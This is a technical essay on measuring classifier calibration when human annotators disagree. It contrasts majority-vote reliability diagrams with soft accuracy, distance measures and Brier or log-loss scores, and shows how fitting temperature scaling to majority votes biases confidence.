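Real models differ from the oracle in that they often predict a class that lost the vote. To see what this does to the diagram, we need soft accuracy, which is the average share of annotators who chose the class the model predicted. If 60% of annotators agree with one prediction and 90% agree with another, the soft accuracy of the two is 0.75. For any bin,

$$\underbrace{\text{acc}_{\text{vote}} - \text{conf}}_{\text{gap against votes}} = \underbrace{(\text{acc}_{\text{soft}} - \text{conf})}_{\text{gap against soft accuracy}} + \underbrace{(\text{acc}_{\text{vote}} - \text{acc}_{\text{soft}})}_{\text{voting term}}$$

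The equation holds because soft accuracy cancels on the right. The gap against soft accuracy shows whether the model overstates or understates how many people agree with it. The voting term depends only on which classes the model predicts and how the annotators voted, not on the model's confidence. In the group of 30 items with a share of 0.70 and five votes each, the gap against soft accuracy is 0 and the voting term is 0.137, so the whole visible gap comes from voting.

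Let $s$ be the share of an item's annotators who chose the predicted class. The voting term is an average over items, where each item contributes $1-s$, which is never negative, if the predicted class won the vote, and $-s$ if it lost. The term is therefore positive for a model that usually picks the winner, but it can be negative for a model that often picks the runner-up.

Suppose people split 0.50/0.45/0.05 over three classes and the model says 0.45/0.50/0.05. It has the two leading classes in the wrong order, but the total variation distance from the annotators is only 0.05. Its prediction loses the vote, so its accuracy is 0 at a confidence of 0.50:

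$$\underbrace{0 - 0.50}_{-0.50} = \underbrace{(0.45 - 0.50)}_{-0.05} + \underbrace{(0 - 0.45)}_{-0.45}$$

On a set of such items, the diagram would show severe overconfidence, nearly all of it from the voting term. If the model had the right order on only half of the items, its accuracy would be 0.50 and its point would be on the diagonal. A nearly correct model therefore often looks underconfident, but it can also look calibrated or overconfident, depending on how often it picks the winner of a close vote.

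Nie and colleagues tested several language models on ChaosNLI and found that accuracy was nearly perfect where annotators largely agreed, but hardly better than random guessing where they disagreed most. For a model that guesses at random among $K$ classes, the expected accuracy against votes and the expected soft accuracy are both $1/K$, so the voting term is zero. The most disputed items, which produce the oracle's largest gaps, may therefore add almost nothing to a real model's apparent underconfidence.

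The voting term can't be negative if a model's accuracy against votes is at least as high as the average largest share, because soft accuracy can't exceed that average, which a model reaches only by always picking the most popular class. On the items that Baan and colleagues used, the average largest share was about 0.75 and RoBERTa's accuracy was 0.74, so its voting term was at worst about −0.01. It was probably well above zero, because RoBERTa missed the majority on about a quarter of the items, and at most half of the annotators can have agreed with it on those. If so, RoBERTa was even more overconfident about individual annotators than its majority-vote diagram suggests.

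If a dataset keeps only the majority labels, the data can't show whether a point above the diagonal comes from an underconfident model or from one whose confidence correctly reflects disagreement among annotators.

### Two peaks and near-ties

The number of peaks in a label distribution doesn't determine the size of the gap between accuracy and confidence that makes a calibrated model look underconfident. Suppose the labels for one item split 0.50/0.25/0.25 and those for another split 0.50/0.45/0.05. The top two classes are close only in the second item. With unlimited votes, a model that matches either distribution has a confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 1, so the gap is 0.50 for both.

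A close second class makes the majority label unstable. Suppose each item gets five votes and we keep only the items on which at least three annotators agree. The most popular class wins about 71% of the time on the 0.50/0.25/0.25 item but only 55% of the time on the 0.50/0.45/0.05 item. The expected gaps between accuracy and confidence are then 0.21 and 0.05. With 100 votes, the most popular class wins more than 99% of the time on the 0.50/0.25/0.25 item. On the 0.50/0.45/0.05 item, it wins about 68% of the time, ties about 4% of the time and loses the rest of the time.

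Near-tied votes reduce the apparent underconfidence on average, because even a perfect model often fails to predict a majority label that is close to random. They also make the diagram less reproducible, since a new panel of annotators would change many of the labels.

Baan and colleagues list some extreme cases from ChaosNLI. In one, the context says that it is long past time to move something, and the statement is "It cannot be moved, now or ever." Thirty-four annotators chose entailment, 34 chose contradiction and 32 chose neutral. Two classes tie for first, so only an arbitrary rule can pick a majority label. In another case, a child kicks a ball toward the goal, and the statement describes a player passing it. The annotators split 36, 33 and 31. The oracle's confidence on that item is 0.36, and its prediction counts as correct.

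Labels that rest on a few votes are a problem even in datasets that most researchers treat as settled. Nie and colleagues relabeled about 15% of the SNLI and MNLI development sets, which have roughly 10,000 items each. The new votes changed the majority label for 3.8% of all items in the SNLI set and 5.1% in the MNLI set. These are minimum figures, since relabeling the remaining items would probably change some of their labels too.

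For ordered ratings, such as scores from 1 to 9, there is a way to measure how far a distribution is from having a single peak. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, use it to study language models that grade texts. They call a distribution unimodal if its probabilities never fall before the peak and never rise after it. Their measure is the smallest amount of probability that one must add to make the distribution unimodal, divided by the new total. For the ratings (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), it is enough to raise the middle value by 0.1, which gives

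$$\frac{0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.091$$

The measure depends on the order of the classes. If we swap the last two values to get (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it drops to 0. Cats, dogs and toads have no natural order, so the result would depend on how someone happened to list them. The measure also doesn't predict the illusion of underconfidence. It is 0.33 for ratings of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and 0 for ratings of (0.5, 0.5, 0), but both are tied votes with a largest share of 0.5. The largest share and its lead over the next class are more useful for judging how much a majority-vote diagram might mislead.

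### Evidence from trained models

The oracle is imaginary, but results that Inoshita and Ueno (2026) report in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* seem to show that real models that learn from label distributions also look worse against majority votes. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 28 emotion categories and three to five raters per comment. They left a RoBERTa model unchanged and trained only a final layer on top of it, once on majority labels and once on the vote shares.

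They did this with a single final layer, with dropout (which averages predictions made with random parts switched off), with an ensemble of five layers, and with their own method, which averages 30 versions of the layer from a random sampling procedure. All the ECEs use the majority label. The last column gives the temperature that best fitted the models trained on vote shares.

| Method | ECE, trained on majority labels | ECE, trained on vote shares | Best temperature, trained on vote shares |
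|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 0.061 | 0.085 | 0.70 |
| Dropout | 0.077 | 0.104 | 0.68 |
| Ensemble | 0.080 | 0.107 | 0.69 |
| Sampling method | 0.248 | 0.193 | 2.02 |

Inoshita and Ueno focus on the sampling method, which had by far the worst ECE even though its predictions were the closest to the annotators' votes. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the votes, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1, was 0.490, against 0.528 for the ensemble. They explain the poor ECE as a structural effect, because predictions that are faithful to the annotators put less probability on the top class, and the ECE penalizes this.

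The temperatures contradict this explanation. If the sampling method had looked underconfident, raising its confidence would have reduced its ECE. Instead, the best temperature was about 2, which lowered confidence and reduced the ECE from 0.193 to 0.079. The method was therefore overconfident, whereas the oracle appeared underconfident.

It is also doubtful that its predictions were closer to the annotators. The total variation distance agrees with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.620 against 0.700), but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes a near-zero probability for a class that some annotators chose, was much worse (2.33 against 1.51 to 1.54). According to the paper, these measures give the same ordering, but its figures for the Kullback–Leibler divergence reverse it.

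The small number of raters may explain the conflict, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence favors overconfidence when there are few votes. If 70% of people would choose one of two classes and each item has one vote, the average divergence is lowest when the stated probability for that class is about 0.82. With three votes, it is lowest at about 0.74. On 1,544 comments that had needed extra raters to settle a disagreement, the version of the method trained on majority labels was farther from the votes than the ensemble was, even by the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

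The three simpler methods give better, but still weak, support for the illusion. Training on vote shares raised their ECE by 0.024 to 0.027, and their best temperatures of about 0.7 indicate that they were underconfident against the majority label. But each result averages only three training runs, and for dropout and the ensemble the increase is about as large as the variation between runs. The single layer trained on majority labels was also underconfident, with a best temperature of 0.79, so training on vote shares can't be the only cause.

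In the experiments of Gheibi and Ghazizadeh on CIFAR-10H, training on label distributions made the ECE better, not worse. They trained a network from scratch on 8,000 of the images and tested it on the other 2,000, with ten repetitions:

| Training labels | Accuracy against the majority vote | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.857 | 0.070 |
| Label distribution | 0.869 | 0.019 |

Their description of the metrics doesn't specify which label the ECE uses. If it uses the majority vote, the network trained on label distributions had almost no gap between confidence and accuracy, so the illusion was too small to notice. If it uses labels drawn from the votes, the low ECE is expected from a network that learned the votes well and isn't evidence about the illusion. Tao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving the two versions separate names. For the version with sampled labels, they draw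 a label for each item from its votes, compute the ECE, and average the results over 100 repetitions.

Even scoring against majority votes would plausibly make a calibrated model look only slightly underconfident on CIFAR-10H, because people disagree much less about these images than about natural language inference. Singh and colleagues put together a set of 1,103 CIFAR-10H images in which disputed ones are heavily overrepresented. The average entropy of the votes was still only 0.24, compared with 0.59 for ChaosNLI, on a scale where 1 means an even split over all classes.

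Singh and colleagues trained pairs of small classifiers on CIFAR-10H, ChaosNLI and a set of texts rated for politeness. In each pair, one classifier learned from majority labels and the other from vote shares. On ChaosNLI, the classifier trained on vote shares matched the majority label more often (55.3% versus 51.8%), and on the other two sets there was no clear difference. The predictions of the classifier trained on vote shares were closer to the annotators' votes on all three sets, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence 32% lower on CIFAR-10H, 16% lower on the politeness texts and 13% lower on ChaosNLI.

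They don't report an ECE, but we can work out how it should change. If majority-vote accuracy stays the same, any drop in average confidence raises the gap (accuracy minus confidence) by the same amount. For a classifier that was very overconfident, this moves the points up toward the diagonal and improves its ECE. For one that was already close to the diagonal, it moves the points above it, so the classifier looks less well calibrated because it has learned how people really disagree.

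## Measuring calibration against the whole label distribution

The smallest fix is to change only the reliability diagram's vertical axis, so that it shows soft accuracy instead of the share of predictions that match the majority vote. In the politeness example, the point at (0.6, 1) moves to (0.6, 0.6), because 60% of annotators agree with the prediction.

The oracle classifier, which looked underconfident against majority votes, now lies on the diagonal. Its confidence $\hat{p}_i$ on item $i$ is the share $\pi_{\hat{y}_i}(x_i)$ of annotators who would choose its predicted class $\hat{y}_i$, so for any bin $B$

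$$\text{acc}_{\text{soft}}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \pi_{\hat{y}_i}(x_i) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \hat{p}_i = \text{conf}(B)$$

A single annotation per item gives the same curve on average if the annotator is chosen at random. That annotator agrees with the prediction with probability $\pi_{\hat{y}_i}(x_i)$, so the expected accuracy of a bin equals its soft accuracy. The curve is noisier because each item contributes a 0 or a 1 instead of a share. In the earlier example of 100 items, the model matches label distributions with largest shares of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55. Chance alone gives this model an ECE of about 0.05 with one vote per item and about 0.007 with 50 votes per item.

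Tao and colleagues, who average the ECE over 100 such draws with 15 equal-width bins, keep this measure because it describes the experience of a user who sees one person's label for each prediction. But noise pushes each ECE upward, so averaging 100 of them doesn't remove the part due to chance. On the 100 items, the average would stay near 0.05 however often one drew new labels. Their ChaosNLI test set has about 1,560 items, for which a model that matched every label distribution would score between 0.02 and 0.03, roughly the same as their best recalibrated models. It's better to average each bin's accuracy over the draws before taking the absolute gaps. With enough draws, this gives the ECE for soft accuracy, which one can compute directly from the vote shares.

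### What the repaired diagram misses

Suppose annotators split 0.50/0.45/0.05 over entailment, neutral and contradiction, and a model predicts 0.50/0.05/0.45. Half of the annotators agree with its first choice, so its point is on the diagonal. But the model gives only 0.05 to neutral, which 45% of annotators chose, and 0.45 to contradiction, which 5% chose. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.40. Per-class diagrams drawn with vote shares would show this error if the model made it consistently, because the neutral diagram would have a point at (0.05, 0.45).

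Errors that cancel between items are harder to find. If 90% of annotators agree with one prediction and 30% with another, and the model gives each a confidence of 0.6, the soft accuracy is 0.6 and the point is again on the diagonal. With two classes, even full-vector calibration can't reveal the problem, because the model's output is the same for both items.

Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, use a decomposition that gives this hidden error its own term. Let $z$ be the stated probability of a class, $q$ the share of annotators who would choose it for a given item, and $c$ the average of $q$ over all items with the same stated probabilities. For a randomly drawn label $y$, which is 1 if the annotator chose the class and 0 otherwise,

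$$\mathbb{E}(y-z)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(c-z)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(q-c)^2}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,q(1-q)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

For the two items, the terms are 0, 0.09 and 0.15, which add up to 0.24. No model can remove the 0.15, because it comes from annotators who disagree about the same item. A better model could remove the 0.09 by telling the two items apart, but a reliability diagram doesn't show this because it shows only the calibration term, which is 0.

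Mimori and colleagues also draw a diagram that compares the implied and actual rates at which two annotators of the same item disagree. A model that assigns probabilities $f_k$ to the classes implies a disagreement rate of $1 - \sum_k f_k^2$. With two classes and a confidence of 0.6, that is 0.48. The actual rates for the two items are 0.18 and 0.42, an average of 0.30, so the point falls well below the diagonal and reveals the hidden error. The diagram needs only two votes per item.

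A model that is calibrated but averages over different items will always overstate disagreement in this way. To correct this, Mimori and colleagues add an output to the network that estimates how much the true shares vary around the predicted probabilities, without changing the class probabilities themselves. They tested the method on more than 90,000 blood cell images, which an average of 5.67 medical technologists per image had sorted into 22 types. The calibration error of the predicted disagreement fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

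### Distances for single items

Baan and colleagues drop the bins and compare the model's output $f(x)$ with the vote shares $\hat{\pi}(x)$ on each item. They propose three measures:

- The distribution error is the total variation distance between $f(x)$ and $\hat{\pi}(x)$, which equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any group of classes.
- The entropy error is $H(f(x)) - H(\hat{\pi}(x))$, where $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. It is positive when the model spreads its probability more evenly than the annotators spread their votes, and negative when the model is too sure.
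- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the classes in the same order as the votes do.

For the model that swapped neutral and contradiction, the entropy error is 0 because the same three numbers appear in a different order. But the ranking is wrong, and the distribution error is 0.40. The ranking score, by contrast, ignores the size of an error. On the loom item, where the votes split 35–34–31, a new panel could easily produce a different order, so a ranking mismatch there means very little.

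On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, RoBERTa matched the full ranking of labels on only 62% of items, and its mean absolute entropy error was 0.30.

To judge whether RoBERTa's average distribution error of 0.26 is large, Baan and colleagues built two "human classifiers" from the annotators' votes. For each item, they drew 20 of the 100 votes, treated the shares among these 20 as a prediction, and measured its distance from the distribution of all 100. They then compared histograms of these distances. The total variation distance was 0.022 between the two human classifiers' histograms and 0.500 between a human classifier's histogram and RoBERTa's. They also report that the Kullback–Leibler divergence was more than 150 times as large for the second pair. That ratio isn't informative, because the two human classifiers differ only by chance, so the divergence between them would shrink toward 0 with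 more items.

For an item with vote shares of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, whose largest share is about average for this dataset, the expected distance between 20 of the votes and all 100 is about 0.08. It would be about 0.10 if the 20 votes came from people outside the 100, so the 20-vote benchmark is slightly too strict. For a panel of three people, the expected distance from the whole population is 0.25. On an item like this, RoBERTa's average error is therefore about what one would get by asking three people and reporting their vote shares.

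The distribution error is not a proper scoring rule when the votes are few, although Baan and colleagues call it one. Suppose 70% of people would choose one of two classes. Against a single vote, predicting 0.7 for that class gives an expected distance of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives 0.30. Against five votes, predicting 0.8 gives the lowest expected distance. With few annotators, overconfident predictions therefore score better on this measure, as they do on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

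### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss don't have this problem. Both extend naturally to label distributions:

$$\text{squared distance} = \sum_k (f_k - \pi_k)^2 \qquad \text{log loss} = -\sum_k \pi_k \log f_k = \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, f) + H(\pi)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only when the model matches the annotators. If one scores the model against a single random vote instead, the expected Brier score is the squared distance plus $1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2$, and the expected log loss is the expression above. The added terms depend only on the annotators, so one vote per item can show which of two models is closer to the label distributions, given enough items.

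The two scores penalize different errors. Here are three outputs for an item on which people split 0.50/0.45/0.05, with natural logarithms:

| Model's output | Gap in repaired diagram | Total variation distance | Entropy error | Squared distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.05 / 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.879 |
| 0.500 / 0.499 / 0.001 | 0 | 0.049 | −0.155 | 0.005 | 0.149 |
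| 0.35 / 0.60 / 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.032 | 0.045 | 0.049 |

The squared distance depends on absolute differences, so it scores the second output much better than the third. Log loss depends on ratios and scores the third better, because the second gives a probability of 0.001 to an answer that 5% of people chose. Log loss is the better choice if missing a rare opinion could cause serious harm, for example when one dermatologist in twenty suspects a melanoma. It is also more sensitive to careless annotation. If one annotator in 100 clicks the wrong button and the model gave that class a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is 0.08, while the squared distance is only 0.0002.

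Published Brier scores can be hard to compare. Tao and colleagues define theirs as the squared distance, yet report values between 0.51 and 0.74 on ChaosNLI. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) uses the same formula on the same items and reports values around 0.1. The models differ, but the higher values are about what we would expect if they included the disagreement term $1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2$.

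Kohli's experiment shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It trained DeBERTa, a language model similar to RoBERTa, on 2,179 ChaosNLI items and tested it on 467 others. The training labels were majority votes, the shares of all 100 votes, or smoothed labels, which take a fixed amount of probability (here 30%) from the majority label and spread it evenly over all three classes. These are averages over five training runs:

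| Measure | Majority votes | Smoothed labels | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE against majority votes | 0.036 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Per-class ECE against vote shares | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| Squared distance | 0.118 | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| KL divergence | 0.226 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Training on vote shares made the model's ordinary ECE much worse but improved every measure that compares its predictions with the vote shares. The entropy correlation measures whether the model is more uncertain on items that people dispute more. Label smoothing doesn't improve this correlation, because every smoothed label has the same entropy and so doesn't indicate which items are disputed. Smoothing still reduces the distances between predictions and vote shares, since lower confidence brings an overconfident model closer to the votes on average.

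Kohli also splits the squared distance into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, as Murphy did for the Brier score, with vote shares in place of outcomes. For the model trained on vote shares, the reliability term is only 0.005 out of a squared distance of 0.079. Nearly all the remaining error therefore comes from differences between items in the same bin, which a per-class reliability diagram can't show. Sampling noise in 100 votes explains less than 0.007 of it. The uncertainty term, 0.247, measures how much the vote shares vary from item to item. Kohli calls it irreducible human disagreement, but a model that matched every item's vote shares would also have a resolution of 0.247, which would cancel the uncertainty term and leave a squared distance of 0.

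Log loss is hard to interpret on its own because its lowest possible value is the average entropy of the label distributions, not 0. A log loss of 0.8 could be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. Lourie and colleagues estimate this lowest value from the votes. They assume that the items' label distributions come from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard family of distributions over probability vectors), fit it to the votes, and calculate the oracle's average loss under the fitted model. In a simulation with three annotators per item, the estimate was within about 1% of the true value. In a simulation where the label distributions did not come from a Dirichlet distribution, it was off by only 0.4%.

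### How many annotators are needed

A vote share has the same kind of standard error as a bin's accuracy, with annotators in place of predictions. For a share of 0.5, it is 0.22 with 5 annotators, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. This error makes even a perfect model look wrong. The table shows what a model would score if it stated the true shares on the item with shares of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05:

| Annotators | Standard error of the largest share | Expected total variation distance | Expected squared distance |
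|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.079 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Adding items to the test set doesn't reduce the part of an item-level distance that comes from chance. The distance takes the absolute value or square of each item's error before averaging, so chance errors don't cancel across items, and a million items with five votes each would still give an average of 0.18. In an ordinary ECE, the chance part shrinks as the test set grows because errors within a bin average out before the absolute value is taken.

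For the squared distance, Mimori and colleagues give an exact correction. The bias comes from squaring the observed share $\hat{\pi}_k$. The average of $\hat{\pi}_k^2$ is too high as an estimate of $\pi_k^2$, because it includes each vote multiplied by itself. The probability that two different annotators both choose class $k$ is exactly $\pi_k^2$, so they count only pairs of different annotators. With $m$ votes on an item, this amounts to

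$$\text{corrected squared distance} = \sum_k (f_k - \hat{\pi}_k)^2 - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_k \hat{\pi}_k(1-\hat{\pi}_k)$$

Suppose five people vote 4–1–0 on an item and the model predicts 0.75/0.20/0.05. The uncorrected squared distance is 0.005, the correction is 0.32/4 = 0.08, and subtracting it gives −0.075. A negative distance makes no sense for one item, but the average over many items is right. In a simulation with a perfect model, the corrected average was close to the true value of 0 even with two votes per item. The correction can't be computed with one vote per item because there are no pairs of votes.

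They correct the binned calibration term in a similar way, by subtracting the estimated variance of each bin's average share. With one vote per item, the corrected term is the debiased estimator from meteorology that Roelofs and colleagues recommend.

Comparing two models on the same items doesn't require the correction, because the bias in the squared distance is the same for both. The bias is also the same for both with KL divergence, but not with total variation distance, where too few votes can change which model scores better.

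Entropy is harder to estimate. If three people happen to agree, the entropy of their votes is 0, even if the population is divided. With $K$ classes and $m$ votes, the entropy of the votes is too low by roughly $(K-1)/(2m)$ on average, or 0.05 for three classes and 20 votes, so a perfect model will look slightly too unsure. Having few votes also distorts the ranking of items by entropy. Kohli found that the entropy of 3 votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, rising to 0.74 with 10 votes and 0.85 with 20. A model whose entropy has a correlation of 0.64 with the entropy of 100 votes would have a correlation of roughly 0.3 with the entropy of three.

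Kohli's main experiment varied the number of votes behind each training label. It measured how much of the improvement from majority votes to 100-vote shares remained:

| Votes per training item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Kohli concludes that about 10 annotators are enough for the KL divergence and 20 to 50 for the entropy correlation. Kohli attributes this difference to the KL divergence depending mostly on the largest label share, which a few votes can estimate, while entropy also depends on the small shares. A smaller experiment with ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe showed the same pattern, with three votes giving 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation.

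These thresholds apply to training. The test labels always came from all 100 annotators, so the experiment doesn't show that 10 votes are enough to measure a model's KL divergence. Noisy labels do less harm in training, because a network learns from thousands of items and the errors in their vote shares partly cancel. The correlations of 0.44, 0.74 and 0.85 are more relevant to evaluation.

The best way to divide a fixed number of votes among items depends on whether they are for a diagram or for item-level distances. Suppose the shares in one bin average 0.7 and vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.2. If 2,000 items get one vote each, the standard error of the bin's soft accuracy is 0.010. If 100 items get 20 votes each, it is 0.022, because there are fewer items to average over. For a diagram, more items are therefore better than more votes per item. But with one vote per item,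 it is impossible to tell how far the model is from the annotators on any particular item, or to correct the squared distance for noise.

### Cheaper ways to learn what people think

Another way to save money is to ask each annotator for more than one choice. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed people images of digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. An annotator who says yes to both 4 and 9 contributes half a vote to each. Each image had about six annotators, and the main measure was the KL divergence, with the Brier score as a check. Six such answers probably contain more information than six single votes. But the resulting distribution mixes each person's own doubt with disagreement between people, so it no longer estimates the share of annotators who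 would choose each class.

Their results are also a reason not to let a model supply the label distributions. Some of their images came from a collection of deliberately ambiguous digits with labels generated by a neural network. People's most common answer differed from the network's label on about a third of these images.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024), in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, replace votes on inference items with estimates by two or three annotators of the probability that the statement is true. To compare a model with these estimates, one turns its output into a single number by assigning 1 to entailment, 0.2 to neutral and 0 to contradiction, then averaging these values weighted by the model's probabilities. They scored five models on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, using both the estimates and 100 votes per item. The two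 rankings were the same, but the differences between models were smaller with the estimates. The three best models were 3.9 percentage points apart when measured with votes and 1.1 points apart with estimates.

Converting a distribution into one number loses information. For the item on which people split 0.50/0.45/0.05, the votes convert to 0.59. The output that swaps the neutral and contradiction probabilities converts to 0.51, a difference of 0.08, although the total variation distance is 0.40. When the values assigned to the labels lie between 0 and 1, the difference between the converted numbers cannot exceed the total variation distance. A large difference therefore proves that a model is far from the annotators, but a small one does not prove that it is close.

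## Recalibrating a model against majority votes

When a diagram shows that a model is overconfident, engineers usually adjust its probabilities instead of retraining it. They most often use temperature scaling, which has a single parameter that they fit to labeled items. If the labels are majority votes, the adjusted probabilities will usually overstate the share of people who agree with the model's predictions.

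### How temperature scaling works

The last layer of a classifier gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$. Guo and colleagues divide every score by the same number $T$, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.87 at $T = 1$, 0.67 at $T = 2$ and 0.98 at $T = 0.5$. Changing $T$ never changes the order of the classes, so the model's predictions and accuracy stay the same.

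They choose the $T$ that gives the lowest average log loss on labeled items the model was not trained on. This cut the ECE of their 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method assumes that the items used to fit $T$ resemble those the model will be used on later.

### Why votes pull the temperature down

Setting the derivative of the log loss to zero gives a simple condition for the best $T$. If $z_{ik}$ is the score of class $k$ on item $i$, $p_{ik}$ its probability after scaling and $y_i$ the item's label, then

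$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}\, z_{ik} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i y_i}$$

The left side is the average score under the model's own probabilities, and it rises as $T$ falls. The right side is the average score of the labels. If we fit to label distributions instead of single labels, the right side becomes the average of $\sum_k \hat{\pi}_k(x_i)\, z_{ik}$, which weights each class's score by its share of the votes.

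A majority vote moves all of an item's label weight to the class with the most votes. The model usually gives that class its highest score, so voting raises the average score of the labeled class and lowers the best temperature $T$.

Suppose a model with two classes has a score difference of 2 on each of 100 items, which gives a confidence of 0.88. Its prediction matches the majority vote on 95 items, but on average 75% of annotators agree with it. The best $T$ for the majority votes is 0.68, which raises the confidence to 0.95. The best $T$ for the label distributions is 1.82, which lowers it to 0.75.

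Tao and colleagues prove a version of this result for a cluster of disputed items. They assume that the model ranks the majority class first on every item and gives it more probability than its share of the votes. The condition above shows that the second assumption isn't needed. The first matters more, because the bias can reverse on items where the model gives the majority label a low score.

Items whose majority label gets a low score from the model, which are mostly its mistakes, raise $T$ and keep it from falling to 0. In their proof, they attribute this effect to clear items, but a clear item that the model gets right also lowers $T$.

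According to a second proposition, the error on an item grows with the entropy of its votes, where error is the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the share of annotators who chose its prediction. The proof assumes that confidence doesn't depend on how much annotators disagree, and that more entropy means a smaller majority. The second assumption always holds for two classes but can fail for three. For example, a 60/20/20 split has more entropy than a 50/50/0 split, even though its largest share is bigger.

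Even under both assumptions, the error doesn't always grow as agreement falls. At a confidence of 0.9, it is 0.1 where everyone agrees, 0 where 90% agree and 0.2 where 70% do. Lower confidence on disputed items would reduce the error there, although Tao and colleagues suggest it would strengthen the result.

The pattern appears in their data. After they fitted $T$ to votes on CIFAR-10H, the average error was about 2% on the least disputed images and about 18% on the most disputed ones.

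### An example with three clusters

Tao and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial points in a plane. All annotators put the left cluster in class 0 and the right cluster in class 2. In the middle cluster, 70% choose class 1 and 30% choose class 2, so the majority label is always class 1. They trained a small network on the majority labels and then recalibrated it on other points with majority labels:

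| | ECE against votes | ECE against sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling ($T = 0.62$) | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

The last column measures agreement with individual annotators. Platt scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin.

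The network had been slightly underconfident about the majority votes, which happened to bring its probabilities closer to the annotators' label frequencies. A temperature of 0.62 removed that underconfidence and made the network more overconfident about individual annotators. If the clusters are equally large, a network that is certain everywhere would be off by 0.30 on a third of the points, or 0.10 on average. All three methods ended near that figure, although they adjust the probabilities in different ways.

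### Results with real annotators

Tao and colleagues then used two image networks on CIFAR-10H and two language models on the SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI. They fitted $T$ on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. All the figures are ECEs against sampled labels:

| Data and model | Before | $T$ from votes | $T$ from label distributions | $T$ from one annotation per item | $T$ from smoothed votes |
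|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% | 1.57% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% | 0.81% | 2.37% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% | 4.16% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% | 3.20% | 2.65% |

For ResNet-50, $T$ was 2.03 when fitted to votes and 3.18 when fitted to label distributions. Fitting to votes helped all four models, unlike in the three clusters. The models were overconfident even relative to the votes, so fitting gave a $T$ above 1, which reduced their overconfidence but not by enough. On ChaosNLI, the differences between the last three columns are small enough to be mostly noise.

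More flexible methods didn't help when fitted to majority votes. Dirichlet calibration recombines the scores of all the classes and has 110 parameters on CIFAR-10H. For RoBERTa-Large, it gave an ECE of 11.55% when fitted to votes, worse than temperature scaling, and 2.57% when fitted to label distributions. Another method, which used features of the model's scores to choose a separate temperature for each item, gave 11.36% when fitted to votes.

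One random annotation per item works as well as the full label distribution for fitting the temperature $T$, because both give the same log loss on average. A single annotation is a noisy estimate of its item's label distribution, but $T$ is one number fitted to thousands of annotations, so most of the noise averages out. In repeated draws on CIFAR-10H, $T$ varied by about 0.04 around 3.17.

Collecting five annotations per item and reducing them to a majority label costs five times as much as collecting one, and gives a worse $T$ for this purpose. A dataset with one randomly chosen annotator per item doesn't have the problem, since there was no vote.

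The method in the last column needs only the majority labels. Tao and colleagues compute the total probability that the model assigns, on average, to classes other than the majority class. They subtract that amount from the majority class's target of 1 and spread it evenly over all the classes. If the model gives the majority class 0.8 on average and there are ten classes, the target is 0.82 for that class and 0.02 for each of the others.

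The method uses the model's uncertainty to estimate human disagreement, but the two may not match. Spreading a fixed 10% instead gave an ECE of 7.44% on CIFAR-10H with ResNet-50, worse than ordinary temperature scaling, so the amount spread matters a great deal.

The method was much less successful with one of the medical models, a vision transformer for skin lesions. It produced a $T$ of 3.98 and reduced the ECE only from 17.0% to 15.5%. Fitting to the label distributions instead gave a $T$ of 2.68 and reduced the ECE to 7.1%.

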